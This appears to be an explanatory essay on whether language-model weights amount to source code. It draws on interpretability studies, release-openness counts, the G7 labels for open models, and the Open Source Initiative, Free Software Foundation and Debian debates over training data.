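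Cammarata finds that neurons in language models often grow from one concept into neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Such a neuron could easily look arbitrary to someone who sees it only at the end of training.

Cammarata preliminarily estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these shares depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

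Shone and Dunlap later measured this more carefully, looking at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron is compatible with this because it adds the same token both times.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Like DeepSeek V4, this model sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The team also switched neurons off and replaced their activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that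 a simulation could have repaired. They concede that some neurons do mix unrelated meanings.

These results show that weights are considerably more readable than most researchers thought in 2023, but also that having only the weights can be limiting. Nearly all the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were hard to interpret until Cammarata changed the architecture and retrained the network on the same data. Then 99–100% of them were easy to interpret, an improvement that nobody could have made by studying the original weights for longer.

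### How far this is from reading source code

The comparison with source code comes from interpretability researchers. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues that compares interpretability to how programmers "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code". In this comparison, the weights are the binary, from which researchers hope to recover the source code.

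Researchers have so far recovered labels for many of a model's parts, but not a program. It is also much easier to tell a passage that activates a neuron from random text than to predict the neuron's exact activation, whereas source code determines a program's behaviour exactly. Cammarata's essay has drawn both enthusiasm and scepticism. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings.

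A model has too many parts to follow easily, even if every label is right. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations for each token with only a 2.9% rise in loss, the measure of prediction error, which suggests that a reader could ignore most neurons most of the time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but usually a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, a person would have to follow about 286,000 of them, and their interactions, to account for one token in the largest model.

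Researchers also risk reading things into the weights that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The title refers to an experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.) The paper recommends testing every explanation against specific alternatives. The predictions and simulations by Tigges and colleagues are a step towards such testing, since a wrong description should do badly at both.

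Two leading teams have given up full reverse engineering as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team now prefers problems where it can measure progress directly (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*), such as investigating why a model behaved badly in a particular case. Such an investigation is closer to debugging a program without its source code than to reading the source.

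Weights resemble object code in that they are hard to read. But a company that releases only a binary keeps a version that its own programmers can read, while no more readable version of a trained model's mechanisms exists. The developer's own interpretability researchers have to start from the same weights. The developer can still withhold the training data, the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

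### What researchers can do with a fully published model

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines which research questions people can answer with and without the weights. It mainly criticizes closed models, which are available only through a company's website or programming interface. The company may change such a model without notice, and outsiders cannot separate the model from the hidden instructions and filters around it.

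Released weights solve these problems because a downloaded model stays the same and researchers can see the probability it gives to every possible next token. For example, they can give it a text about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A model that understands the situation should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if neither is the most probable word. Researchers can't compare these probabilities in a closed model that returns only generated text.

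The table summarises what Michaelov and colleagues conclude about weights.

| Purpose of the research | Are the weights enough? | What else may be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do a task | Yes | Nothing |
| Measure a model's behaviour or compare models | Yes | Details of the software and hardware; training data, to check for test questions |
| Explain a model's internal mechanisms | Sometimes | Training data or training code |
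| Find out how training data affects behaviour | Often not | Training data, checkpoints and gradients; ideally several training runs |

Checking the training data for test questions matters because a model trained on those questions may score well by reproducing memorized answers. Someone who has only the weights usually can't rule this out.

Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as the most open models, since their developers also publish the data, training code and checkpoints. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study in which researchers put new information into OLMo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it. The Initiative writes that the study was possible only because Ai2, the research institute behind OLMo, had published the data and checkpoints.

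That seems right for the study as a whole, though researchers could do part of it with weights alone. They could fine-tune any open-weight model on invented facts, continue training it on other text and test how soon it forgets the facts. But they could start only from the end of training, so they could not learn whether the model would have remembered the same facts better or worse if it had been trained on them earlier. If they used real facts, they also would not know whether those facts were already in the model's training data.

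*Deep Ignorance* similarly depended on published material. The team used Pythia's architecture and a public collection of web text, then released their own data, filtering code and models. Other researchers can therefore compare models that differ in a known part of their training data. Fine-tuning a single released model cannot provide this comparison, because there is no matching model trained on different data.

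### Does the cost of training matter?

People who regard weights as source code often argue that hardly anybody retrains a large model to make a small change. Fine-tuning takes far less computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning a model that is small by current standards covered 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Training from scratch covered 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many. The computation for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so training from scratch would have taken the same two processors about three and a half years.

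The usual reply is that a binary is not source code, however much it cost to compile. If a company spent $100,000 on cloud computing to compile a program and published only the result, nobody would call it source code, even if few people could afford to repeat the compilation.

The reply is correct that a high price proves nothing by itself. But it omits that the company's programmers would make their next change in the source text and pay for another compilation, because the binary gives them no good way to make it. AI developers often choose to fine-tune the weights, even though they also have the data and the training code. The argument for weights as source code is therefore better when it relies on this practice and treats cost as only one reason for it.

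What developers need, however, depends on the change they want to make. Fine-tuning is enough for a new tone or answer format, but a developer who wants knowledge to be absent, not just suppressed, will go back to the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, who had access to everything, filtered the data and also altered finished weights. The combination resisted some attempts to restore the knowledge better than filtering alone did. For developers like these, the weights are only part of the preferred form for modification.

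Repeating only the final phase of training is another option, between fine-tuning a finished model and paying for the whole training run again. In *Deep Ignorance*, the final phase used 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, and the strict and mild filters differed only in this phase. Someone with a checkpoint from the end of the main phase, the final-phase data and the training code could therefore change the filter and produce a new model for about one-eleventh of the full cost. Someone with only the finished weights can't do this, even if they can afford the training, because the developer didn't publish the other files.

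If practice determines the preferred form, the data and training code may well be that form for almost any change to a small model. Retraining the one-neuron program takes four rows of data, and Cammarata was able to retrain InceptionV1 at many different sizes. The same kind of weight file would then be object code for these models but source code for a model that is too expensive to retrain. A file could also go from source code to object code as computing becomes cheaper.

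## What developers publish and how it is labelled

Repeating even the last phase of training requires files that the developer may not have published. Several groups have counted how often developers publish these files, and the G7 has proposed labels that depend partly on whether they are available.

### The G7's four labels

The G7's digital and technology ministers (2026) approved a "Vision" on AI openness in Paris on 29 May. They regard openness as a spectrum and want developers to state which components they publish instead of just calling a model open. They define four labels, all of which require the release to be free of charge.

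| Label | Weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Required | Required | All of it | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Required | Required | All of it, with exceptions | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Required | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Required | Not required | Not required | Restricts use |

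The ministers call inference code "deployment code", and they include code that makes a model compatible with standard inference software. Their definition of training code covers the code that processes and filters the data, the code that runs the training with all its settings, the testing code, the tokenizer and the specification of the architecture. A developer who publishes a training loop but not the data-filtering code therefore doesn't qualify for either of the top two labels.

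The exceptions for training data apply only where sharing the data is legally or technically impossible. Developers must then describe the missing data in detail, including where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped to draft the Vision, notes that its own definition of Open Source AI allows wider exceptions.

The Vision is a non-binding reference, so no one has to use its labels. The ministers define weights as "learned numerical parameters" and never call them source code or executable code. They use "open source" to describe licences and whole releases, so a developer can release weights under an open-source licence without the release counting as Open Source AI.

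The bottom two labels require the same components and differ only in the licence. The typology therefore classifies releases by both what the developer publishes and what recipients may do with it, and some releases fit it badly. For example, if a developer published the weights, all the code and all the data but prohibited commercial use, the only label that would fit is Weights Available AI, which would also apply if the developer had published only the weights and deployment code. The ministers acknowledge that their typology isn't exhaustive.

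The Model Openness Framework is more detailed and avoids some of this by assessing each component's licence separately. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), the framework distinguishes 17 components, including test data, evaluation results and documentation, and sorts models into three classes: Open Model, Open Tooling and Open Science.

### Counts of prominent models

In the week the Vision appeared, the analyst firm RedMonk applied the G7's labels to 68 models it was already tracking. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* classifies 28 of them as closed, 20 as Open Weights AI and 20 as Weights Available AI. None qualifies for either of the top two labels.

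Developers differ in how much of their training process they publish. IBM publishes detailed documentation of its training methods, but not the code. Meta has released scripts for fine-tuning its Llama models. DeepSeek has arguably gone furthest, releasing some code for reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and for distillation, but not everything needed to train a model.

RedMonk left out fully published models such as OLMo and Pythia because they weren't very competitive with the other models. Its count of zero therefore applies only to commercially prominent models and doesn't measure how many fully published models exist. RedMonk concludes that the G7 has in effect made "open weights" the standard term, since no major model meets the definition of Open Source AI. That may be right for companies choosing a model to deploy, but researchers who study the effects of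 training data depend on the models RedMonk omitted.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Its introduction, however, praises a Swiss consortium for releasing a national model with its weights, data and training code.

RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* reports that 51% of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking by September 2026, or about 49, were open in some way. The share was 59% before RedMonk added 28 models to the set, so the drop isn't good evidence that developers are becoming more secretive.

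A label applies only to one release, not to the developer's other models. OpenAI eventually published the weights of GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025. Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but released the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a licence that restricts commercial use.

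### Licences across Hugging Face

Gabriel Toscano of Duke University, who works with the Open Source Initiative, searched Hugging Face for models with the word "open" in their names or descriptive data and got 20,069 results. According to the Open Source Initiative's *open source ai discovery*, 23.4% of them have an Apache 2.0 licence, 5.4% have an MIT licence, and 58% have an unknown licence.

The G7's labels can't be assigned to that 58%, since every label depends on the licence. The sample is also rough. Toscano said in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025) that the search had returned some models that didn't belong. Most of the models were adaptations of others, so they don't represent thousands of independent decisions about what to publish.

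Toscano also examined the releases of large AI companies and found that they generally put their largest open models under custom licences with restrictions, and smaller or older ones under standard licences. Qwen 3.8 fits this pattern, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large model under the MIT licence, doesn't. A year later, Toscano, now the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Fellow, gave a talk at the same conference on the state of Open Source AI in 2026 (Open Source Initiative, *ATO 2026*, 2026).

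Standard licences are more common among the models people use most. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that five of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have a licence the Initiative has approved, as do half of RedMonk's 40. The Initiative adds that an approved licence doesn't make a model Open Source AI.

### How often the training data is available

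*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of disclosure on Hugging Face, uses the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. It covers the 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads. The site's automatic records often lack information about training data, so the researchers paid trained annotators to look for it. The annotators covered the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in all, which account for 49.6% of all downloads.

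| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Training data disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

These are shares of downloads, which can differ greatly from shares of models. If one model with public data has 900 downloads and nine models without public data have 100 in total, data is public for 90% of downloads but only 10% of models.

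Longpre and colleagues conclude that in 2025 downloads of merely open-weight models overtook downloads of "truly open source" ones for the first time. However, they classify models as open source based on the data, without checking for training code, so some of these models could fail to meet the G7's definition.

The fall from 79.3% to 39.8% also has more than one possible cause. Developers may have become more secretive, or users may have moved to kinds of models whose developers never disclosed much. The second explanation must account for some of the fall. Text encoders such as Google's BERT, which are mostly small models for classifying or searching text, made up 76.8% of downloads up to 2022 but 32.8% by 2025, when people were downloading many more models that generate text.

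### Audits of single releases

Comparing successive models from the same developer helps to separate these explanations. In *What Carries Forward*, Islam and Zaman (2026) did this for 41 releases from 17 model families, using 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining. The criteria came from a transparency index whose 2025 edition was published by Stanford researchers. A language model first reviewed the technical reports and official documentation, and both researchers then checked every score.

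In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases from the same family, the later release met fewer criteria in 11, more in six and the same number in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its first three entries to 3 for V4 Flash. Meta's report on the first Llama model named the data sources and gave the proportion of each, but the reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have no equivalent list. At least some developers have therefore become less forthcoming, although the differences are usually small.

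The contrast between types of release is much larger.

| | 27 open-weight releases | 14 open-source or reproducible releases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 24 | 5.19 | 16.07 |
| Range of scores | 1–10 | 14–18 |
| Gave access to the training code | 0 | 14 |
| Described the data well enough to replicate it | 0 | 14 |

Islam and Zaman point out that this result is partly circular, because they sorted the releases into the two groups by the availability of code and data. The zeros and fourteens in the last two rows mostly reflect that sorting. The open-weight group also includes Llama and Gemma models, whose licences restrict use, so it covers both of the G7's lower labels.

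Even the second group documents little about some aspects of its data. None of its 14 releases met the criterion for reporting the mix of languages, and only three met the one for subject areas. Where developers hadn't provided these details, someone with the full dataset could work them out. A low score can also reflect a strict criterion. None of the 41 releases met the criterion for outside access to data, although several of the developers publish their datasets.

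All these studies indicate that developers of prominent open-weight models rarely publish the training code and data. They can't show whether that material is source code, because counting published files doesn't measure which files developers prefer to work on when they change a model. If training code and data are source code, nearly every prominent open-weight model is published without part of its source code.

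### Three current releases

The table compares Apertus 1.5, a fully published Swiss model from October 2026, with two models whose developers released only the weights and the means to run them. DeepSeek V4 has an open-source licence. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and its own licence.

| | Apertus 1.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
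| Deployment code | Yes, at least for evaluating the model | Yes | Runs in SGLang, a standard inference program |
| Training code | Yes | No | None announced |
| Training data | All datasets public | No, only a general description | No, not even its size |
| Licence for the weights | Apache 2.0 | MIT | Kimi K3 License |
| Restrictions on use | None in the licence, but a separate acceptable-use policy | None | Large hosting businesses need a separate agreement |
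| Closest G7 label | Open Source AI with Open Data | Open Weights AI | Weights Available AI |

Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 get different labels because of a clause in K3's licence. The clause, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, applies to companies that sell access to models running on their own servers. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue of more than $20 million over 12 months, it must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The previous model, K2, had a milder licence. It was the MIT licence with an added requirement that companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the name "Kimi K2" in their product. RedMonk didn't accept even that as an open-source licence.

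Willison gives Moonshot credit for consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source". The G7 ministers reserve "open weight" for models under an open-source licence, so K3 does not meet their definition. Most people use the term for any model whose weights they can download, so Moonshot's wording would mislead only readers who had the G7's definition in mind. NVIDIA's page for K3 lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed".

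Apertus 1.5 is the closest of the three to the top label, but it may not fully meet it, for two reasons. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an acceptable-use policy and gated distribution, which usually means that users must accept conditions or share information before downloading a model. If the policy binds users as a licence condition would, the release has use restrictions despite its Apache licence. The G7's top label also requires the training data itself to be under an open-source licence. The Apertus team put open licences on the datasets it built, but public datasets from other sources may not have them.

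Even when developers publish everything, users normally can't check that the data and code produced the weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a model released with a tool that lets users rerun any single training step and check that the result matches the published record bit for bit. None of the G7's labels requires such a check.

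## How open-source organisations decided what the source of a model is

Three organisations that judge what counts as source code in ordinary software have asked their communities which files people need to change a model. The Open Source Initiative recruited volunteers, published drafts and collected endorsements. The Free Software Foundation set up a working group without a deadline. Debian, whose volunteers assemble a free operating system from other people's programs, debated a binding rule on its public mailing lists. These consultations were not representative surveys, but together they give a fair idea of what people who work with open software will accept.

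### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative says that when it began working on AI, nobody had a clear answer to what the preferred form for modifying an AI system was, so it offered to find one with the wider community.

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition Process* describes how the organisation developed its definition in 2024, using working groups, numbered drafts and an online public meeting every two weeks. The release candidate needed support from at least two representatives of each of six stakeholder groups, and the final version at least five from each, or 30 people in all. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* later counted 35 names on the list of supporters. The definition therefore had the support it required, but 30 people is a small number for a rule meant to cover a whole field.

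Early on, the volunteer groups considered which components people need to modify an AI system. They suggested that the code for training and data processing was more important than access to the training and testing data. The Initiative reports that volunteers' later trials of the definition on real models confirmed this.

This is the closest any of the three organisations came to asking practitioners about the preferred form for modification. But the volunteers chose themselves, and ranking one item below another doesn't show that it is unnecessary. Someone can consider the training code more important than the data and still need both, since the code can't train a model without data. Training data also remained contentious until the end. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists a two-day workshop on the subject, held in Paris with 18 participants in October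 2024, the month the final version appeared.

Under the text of the definition, published by the Open Source Initiative, the preferred form for modifying a machine-learning system has three parts:

- Code: all the source code that trains and runs the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, and the settings.
- Parameters: the weights and other configuration settings.
- Data information: a complete description of the training data, including its origin and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, with lists of all the data that is public or that others can get from third parties, even for a fee.

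The same conditions apply to a developer who publishes only one component, so "Open Source weights" must come with the code and data information used to derive them. The Initiative therefore treats weights as only part of the preferred form.

Checkpoints appear in the definition only as something the parameters might include, and the Open Source Initiative calls them "nice to have" in a comparison with open weights. A model can therefore meet the definition even if users cannot repeat the last phase of its training without repeating the earlier ones.

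The text and the Initiative's explanations of it differ on whether developers have to publish any data. The text requires only a description of the data and lists of where to find it. In its answers to frequent questions, the Initiative adds that developers must share all the data they legally can, and Maffulli wrote the same in reply to Schneier. Suppose a developer paid people to write 50,000 questions and answers for training, owns the rights to them, and prefers to keep them private. A careful description seems to satisfy the text but not the explanations.

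The volunteers' trial gave these results:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 |
| Would probably pass with different legal terms | BLOOM, Starcoder2, Falcon |
| Failed, for lack of components, unsuitable terms or both | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |

The Initiative treats these results as part of the drafting work and does not certify individual models.

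### Why the Initiative does not call training data source code

In its main argument, the Initiative compares AI with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People wrote the kernel's source code, developers can read and change it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the binary from it. A language model develops its behaviour during training, often in ways nobody predicted, and even its creators struggle to repeat the training.

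This comparison supports the Initiative less than it seems to. People wrote most of the text in a training set and can read and edit it, so the data is easier to read than the weights. The comparison shows that training is different from compiling, but it doesn't show which files people need when they want a different model.

The Initiative also argues that researchers and practitioners don't "necessarily" use the training data when they modify a trained model. This is true of fine-tuning but not of filtering, so it shows only that the data is sometimes part of what people work on. The Initiative more or less accepts this, since it counts all shareable training data as part of the preferred form for modifying a model. In ordinary software that form is called source code, a term the Initiative no longer uses for it here.

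The Open Source Initiative demands the training code for a model, although its Open Source Definition has never demanded a compiler for software. It explains the difference by saying that compilers are standardised and training code isn't. A programmer who receives C code can use any of several compilers, but someone who receives a dataset and a description of an architecture can get the training program only from its developer.

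Critics attacked the definition as soon as it appeared. Schneier called it terrible because it allows secret training data. FOSS Force quotes Bruce Perens, who is usually credited with writing the original Open Source Definition, as saying that a new one was unnecessary. Perens would apply the original definition to both the system's software and the training data, which he treats as the model's source code.

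Bradley Kuhn, a long-time free software advocate, objected that the definition does not require anyone to be able to reproduce a large language model. A summary of Kuhn's post in the Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2024) also criticises the Initiative's reason for leniency, that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless. That reason is weak because the training data for Pythia and OLMo was already public. Some systems could therefore have met a stricter rule on access to data, though perhaps none could have met a rule that every text must have a free licence.

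The Open Source Initiative replies that the Open Source Definition doesn't require reproducibility either and only makes it possible. But anyone with the source code of an ordinary program can compile it straight away, while someone with only a description of a dataset has to find or make another dataset before training anything.

A post on the Initiative's forum, *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, raised a different kind of objection. Its author trained a transformer with 5 million parameters to memorise and reproduce the source code of version 1.0 of the Linux kernel, released in 1994. The kernel is under the GPL, but the model and its whole pipeline are under the MIT licence, and the author argued that this complied fully with draft 0.0.8 of the definition. Whether it is lawful is a question for copyright law, but the example is a problem for every side of the debate over what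 source means. The training data is source code in the ordinary sense, but it is the kernel's source code, and nobody would edit it to change how a transformer works.

### Data that nobody may share

The Initiative defends its data rule mostly with cases like medicine, where the law may let a hospital train a model on patient records but not publish them. Some Indigenous knowledge has protections that conflict with open licences. Even public-domain material can be a problem, because countries define the public domain differently. A developer may be sure of its own right to use a text but unable to promise the same right to a user abroad.

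The Initiative therefore sorts training data into four classes:

| Class | What the developer owes |
|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | The data itself |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable, such as personal information | A detailed description |

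For unshareable data, the description has to be good enough for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. A user could also drop that data and retrain the model on the rest. In the comments under Schneier's post, Maffulli added the example of federated learning, in which several institutions train one model together without sharing their data, so no one holds the complete dataset.

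Critics can accept this and still deny that such a model is open source. A company that may not publish one module of a program because it belongs to a supplier has a good excuse, but the program still comes without part of its source. Schneier conceded that the Initiative had a point about medical data and proposed calling these models "open weights" instead. The second hospital's model would also differ from the first one's, because it would be trained on other patients' data. It might work just as well, but it would not help anyone find out why the original misdiagnosed somebody.

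The medical cases show that a strict rule has a drawback. The Initiative expects that requiring all the data would confine Open Source AI to a tiny niche. That is a reason to want a lenient definition, but it doesn't affect whether the missing records are source.

### The Free Software Foundation's unfinished criteria

The Free Software Foundation judges software by four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to share copies, and to share changed versions. Studying and changing a program requires access to its source code.

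In December 2016, *Machine learning and copyleft* (Hartley, 2016) described a free system with a public dataset, a training program and a trained model. Someone improves the training program, uses it to train a new model and publishes the model without the improved program. Hartley asked whether the GPL could prevent this. Richard Stallman, founder and then president of the Free Software Foundation, answered that the training program is effectively a compiler, the dataset is the source code and the model is the object code. He said that publishing a model made from a privately modified dataset would be unethical, like publishing a program without its source, but advised against trying to prevent it through the licence of either program.

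The Foundation no longer describes it that way. In February 2025, its executive director, Kooyman, and its licensing manager, Siewicz, presented their work in progress at FOSDEM, a free-software conference in Brussels. In *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, they state that the parts of an application that are not software have no equivalent of source code. Those parts include the training and testing data, the model's structure, its starting values and the settings of the training run. All of them can matter to someone who wants to study or change the system.

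The Foundation's practical demand is nevertheless as strict as Stallman's. In its October 2024 statement, quoted by FOSS Force, it refuses to call an application free unless all its training data and the scripts that process it respect the four freedoms. At the conference, the speakers added that users must be able to retrain a model from scratch, not just train it further. According to the transcript, the Free Software Foundation's *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications* (2025), this was because they believed further training cannot remove a bias that training has built into a model. They were not certain, and listed this among the questions on which they wanted advice.

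For medical data, the Foundation judges whether an application is free separately from whether using it is excusable, while the Initiative combines the two judgements. An application whose developer can't release patient records is always nonfree. Using it may still be excusable if it does something vital to society, such as diagnosing disease, provided that its software is free and users get it in a form that reasonably supports further training, retraining or both. An audience member raised a harder case, a system that detects images of child sexual abuse, whose training data nobody could publish. The speakers said they were still considering whether a nonfree system can be justified there, but they would not call it "almost free".

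On the Initiative's forum, in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, one of its defenders took the statement as a sign of agreement, since both organisations deny that training data is source code in the usual sense. They do agree on that point, but the defender also suggested that the Foundation had not clearly demanded free training data. That is hard to reconcile with the statement or with the talk, in which the speakers said they did not support the Initiative's conclusion.

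In 2025 the speakers expected that their criteria would not take years, but no final version seems to have appeared. The *Machine Learning Team* page of the Free Software Directory, the Foundation's list of free programs, rates only the software in machine-learning applications and says that work on the rest continues. Meanwhile, the Foundation has repeated its demands in particular disputes. TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026) reports that in March 2026 it urged Anthropic and other developers to release their models, training configurations and source code under a free licence. A post from the following month, quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, says users need the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model and, as a separate item, the source code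 of the software.

### Debian's proposal

Debian had the most practical reason to decide, because it has to assign each file to a section of its archive. The main section, which is the operating system proper, accepts only works that meet the Debian Free Software Guidelines, on which the Open Source Initiative based its own definition. Works that don't meet the guidelines can go into the non-free section, and free programs that depend on such works go into contrib. Debian also wants the source code on its own servers, whereas the GPL lets distributors offer to supply it instead.

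The question had already come up at Debian in 2009, when Mathieu Blondel suggested on its legal list that a trained model could be free without its data. A respondent asked what "the source form of the work" means for such a model, and said that every recipient would have to be able to get that source, whatever it was.

Sixteen years later, the developer Mo Zhou proposed that models under a free licence "without original training data or program" would not meet the guidelines and could not enter main. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records the text, eight developers who seconded it, and a discussion period that began on 21 April. The proposal left open whether such models could go into non-free. Zhou also thanked companies for publishing models under permissive licences and called this a generous act.

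In a comment on the news site LWN (*Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*), geofft (2025) pointed out that the short text did not settle whether the data had to be in Debian's archive or only available somewhere. One developer, Ian Jackson, thought it obvious that data and training code would have to be in main. In that case the data would need a free licence, and a model trained on public web pages would not qualify even if anyone could download the same pages. The text also didn't cover training programs that run only with CUDA, NVIDIA's proprietary software for its processors. Debian can't put a program that depends on CUDA into main, but the finished model may run without it.

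Another developer, Thorsten Glaser, went further in a rival text, the *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025). It demanded the same freedom for models as for any other work and allowed training only on works that the developer had legally obtained and used. It also treated the output of a generative model as derived from the training data, so a program written with the help of a nonfree model could not enter main either.

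### The backgammon program

A participant soon asked how many packages already in main would break the rule. Russ Allbery named one, GNU Backgammon (gnubg), which Allbery used to maintain for Debian. It plays using a small neural network, and the package contained the network's weights but not the games or the program used to train them. Allbery (2025) suspected that no source for the weights existed anywhere, because the training had involved a lot of manual work and the developers rarely returned to it.

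Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist and Debian developer, had already reported in the same thread that gnubg's training program was available under the GPL and its training data was available without any licence (Zacchiroli 2025). To find them, he had to write to gnubg's developers, who sent him some of the links privately. He could download everything but could not rerun the training. The first obstacle was that all the code was in Python 2, an old version of the language that Debian no longer supplies.

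The usual objection about size doesn't apply to gnubg, whose network takes up less than 1 MiB and its data about 80 MiB. The training text for each of O'Brien and colleagues' models would fill roughly 2 terabytes at four bytes per token, more than 20,000 times as much as gnubg's data. The difficulties with gnubg were that a licence was missing, the code was outdated and nobody had looked for years. Zacchiroli thought gnubg could probably stay in main if someone did enough work to repeat the training at least once.

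Seven years earlier, Allbery (2018) had argued in a message that the same weights were the preferred form for modification because, as far as Allbery knew, the original developers had nothing that users lacked. If the developers wanted to change the network, they would train it further or start again, just as a user would. This argument treats weights as source when developers and users have the same means of changing the model. Zacchiroli's search showed that Allbery's assumption about the developers was wrong, or at least that they had kept a dataset that Debian's users did not receive.

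### Mahinovs and Allbery

Aigars Mahinovs became the main opponent of Zhou's proposal. Mahinovs (2025) argued in the thread that, in practice, people who want a language model for a particular company or subject take a general model and train it further. He concluded that the "binary" is the form they prefer to modify, and that they need the original data only to re-create the model.

Mahinovs supported this with the desert-island test, which Debian's contributors use to judge licences. They consider whether a castaway with a computer but no network connection could still exercise the freedoms a licence grants. A castaway can't download the vast amount of data needed to retrain a model, but can adapt a model already on the computer.

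Another example was a programmer's editor that saves its settings as an unreadable dump of memory. An expert spends years refining a configuration through the menus, then publishes the dump as the default. Mahinovs suggested that the source of the configuration is the dump, not the expert's years of experience. The example is clever because it shows that something can be modifiable without being readable. But the editor's menus show what each setting is and let the user change exactly one of them, which no program can do for the weights of a language model.

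A second message, from Mahinovs, went further and denied that a model is software at all. It compared a model to the map data that navigation software uses to work out a route. Nobody calls the map a program or expects a user to survey the world again, and the user can still add an island or delete a whole country. Mahinovs thought that people could add and remove knowledge in a language model in much the same way. This is roughly right about adding knowledge but wrong about removing it. A country deleted from a map is gone, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found that knowledge which developers had suppressed in finished weights came back after a little fine-tuning.

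*Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025) supported Mahinovs with an example from spam filtering. The participant who wrote it runs rspamd, a filter that learns from messages its user marks as spam. Each time the user marks a message, the filter's model is updated without the earlier messages, many of which no longer exist. The participant thought it should be possible to publish such a filter as free software.

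Allbery was not persuaded that training a model further counts as modifying it, and compared further training to using somebody else's code library without changing the library. The comparison suits LoRA better than full fine-tuning, which changes the original weights.

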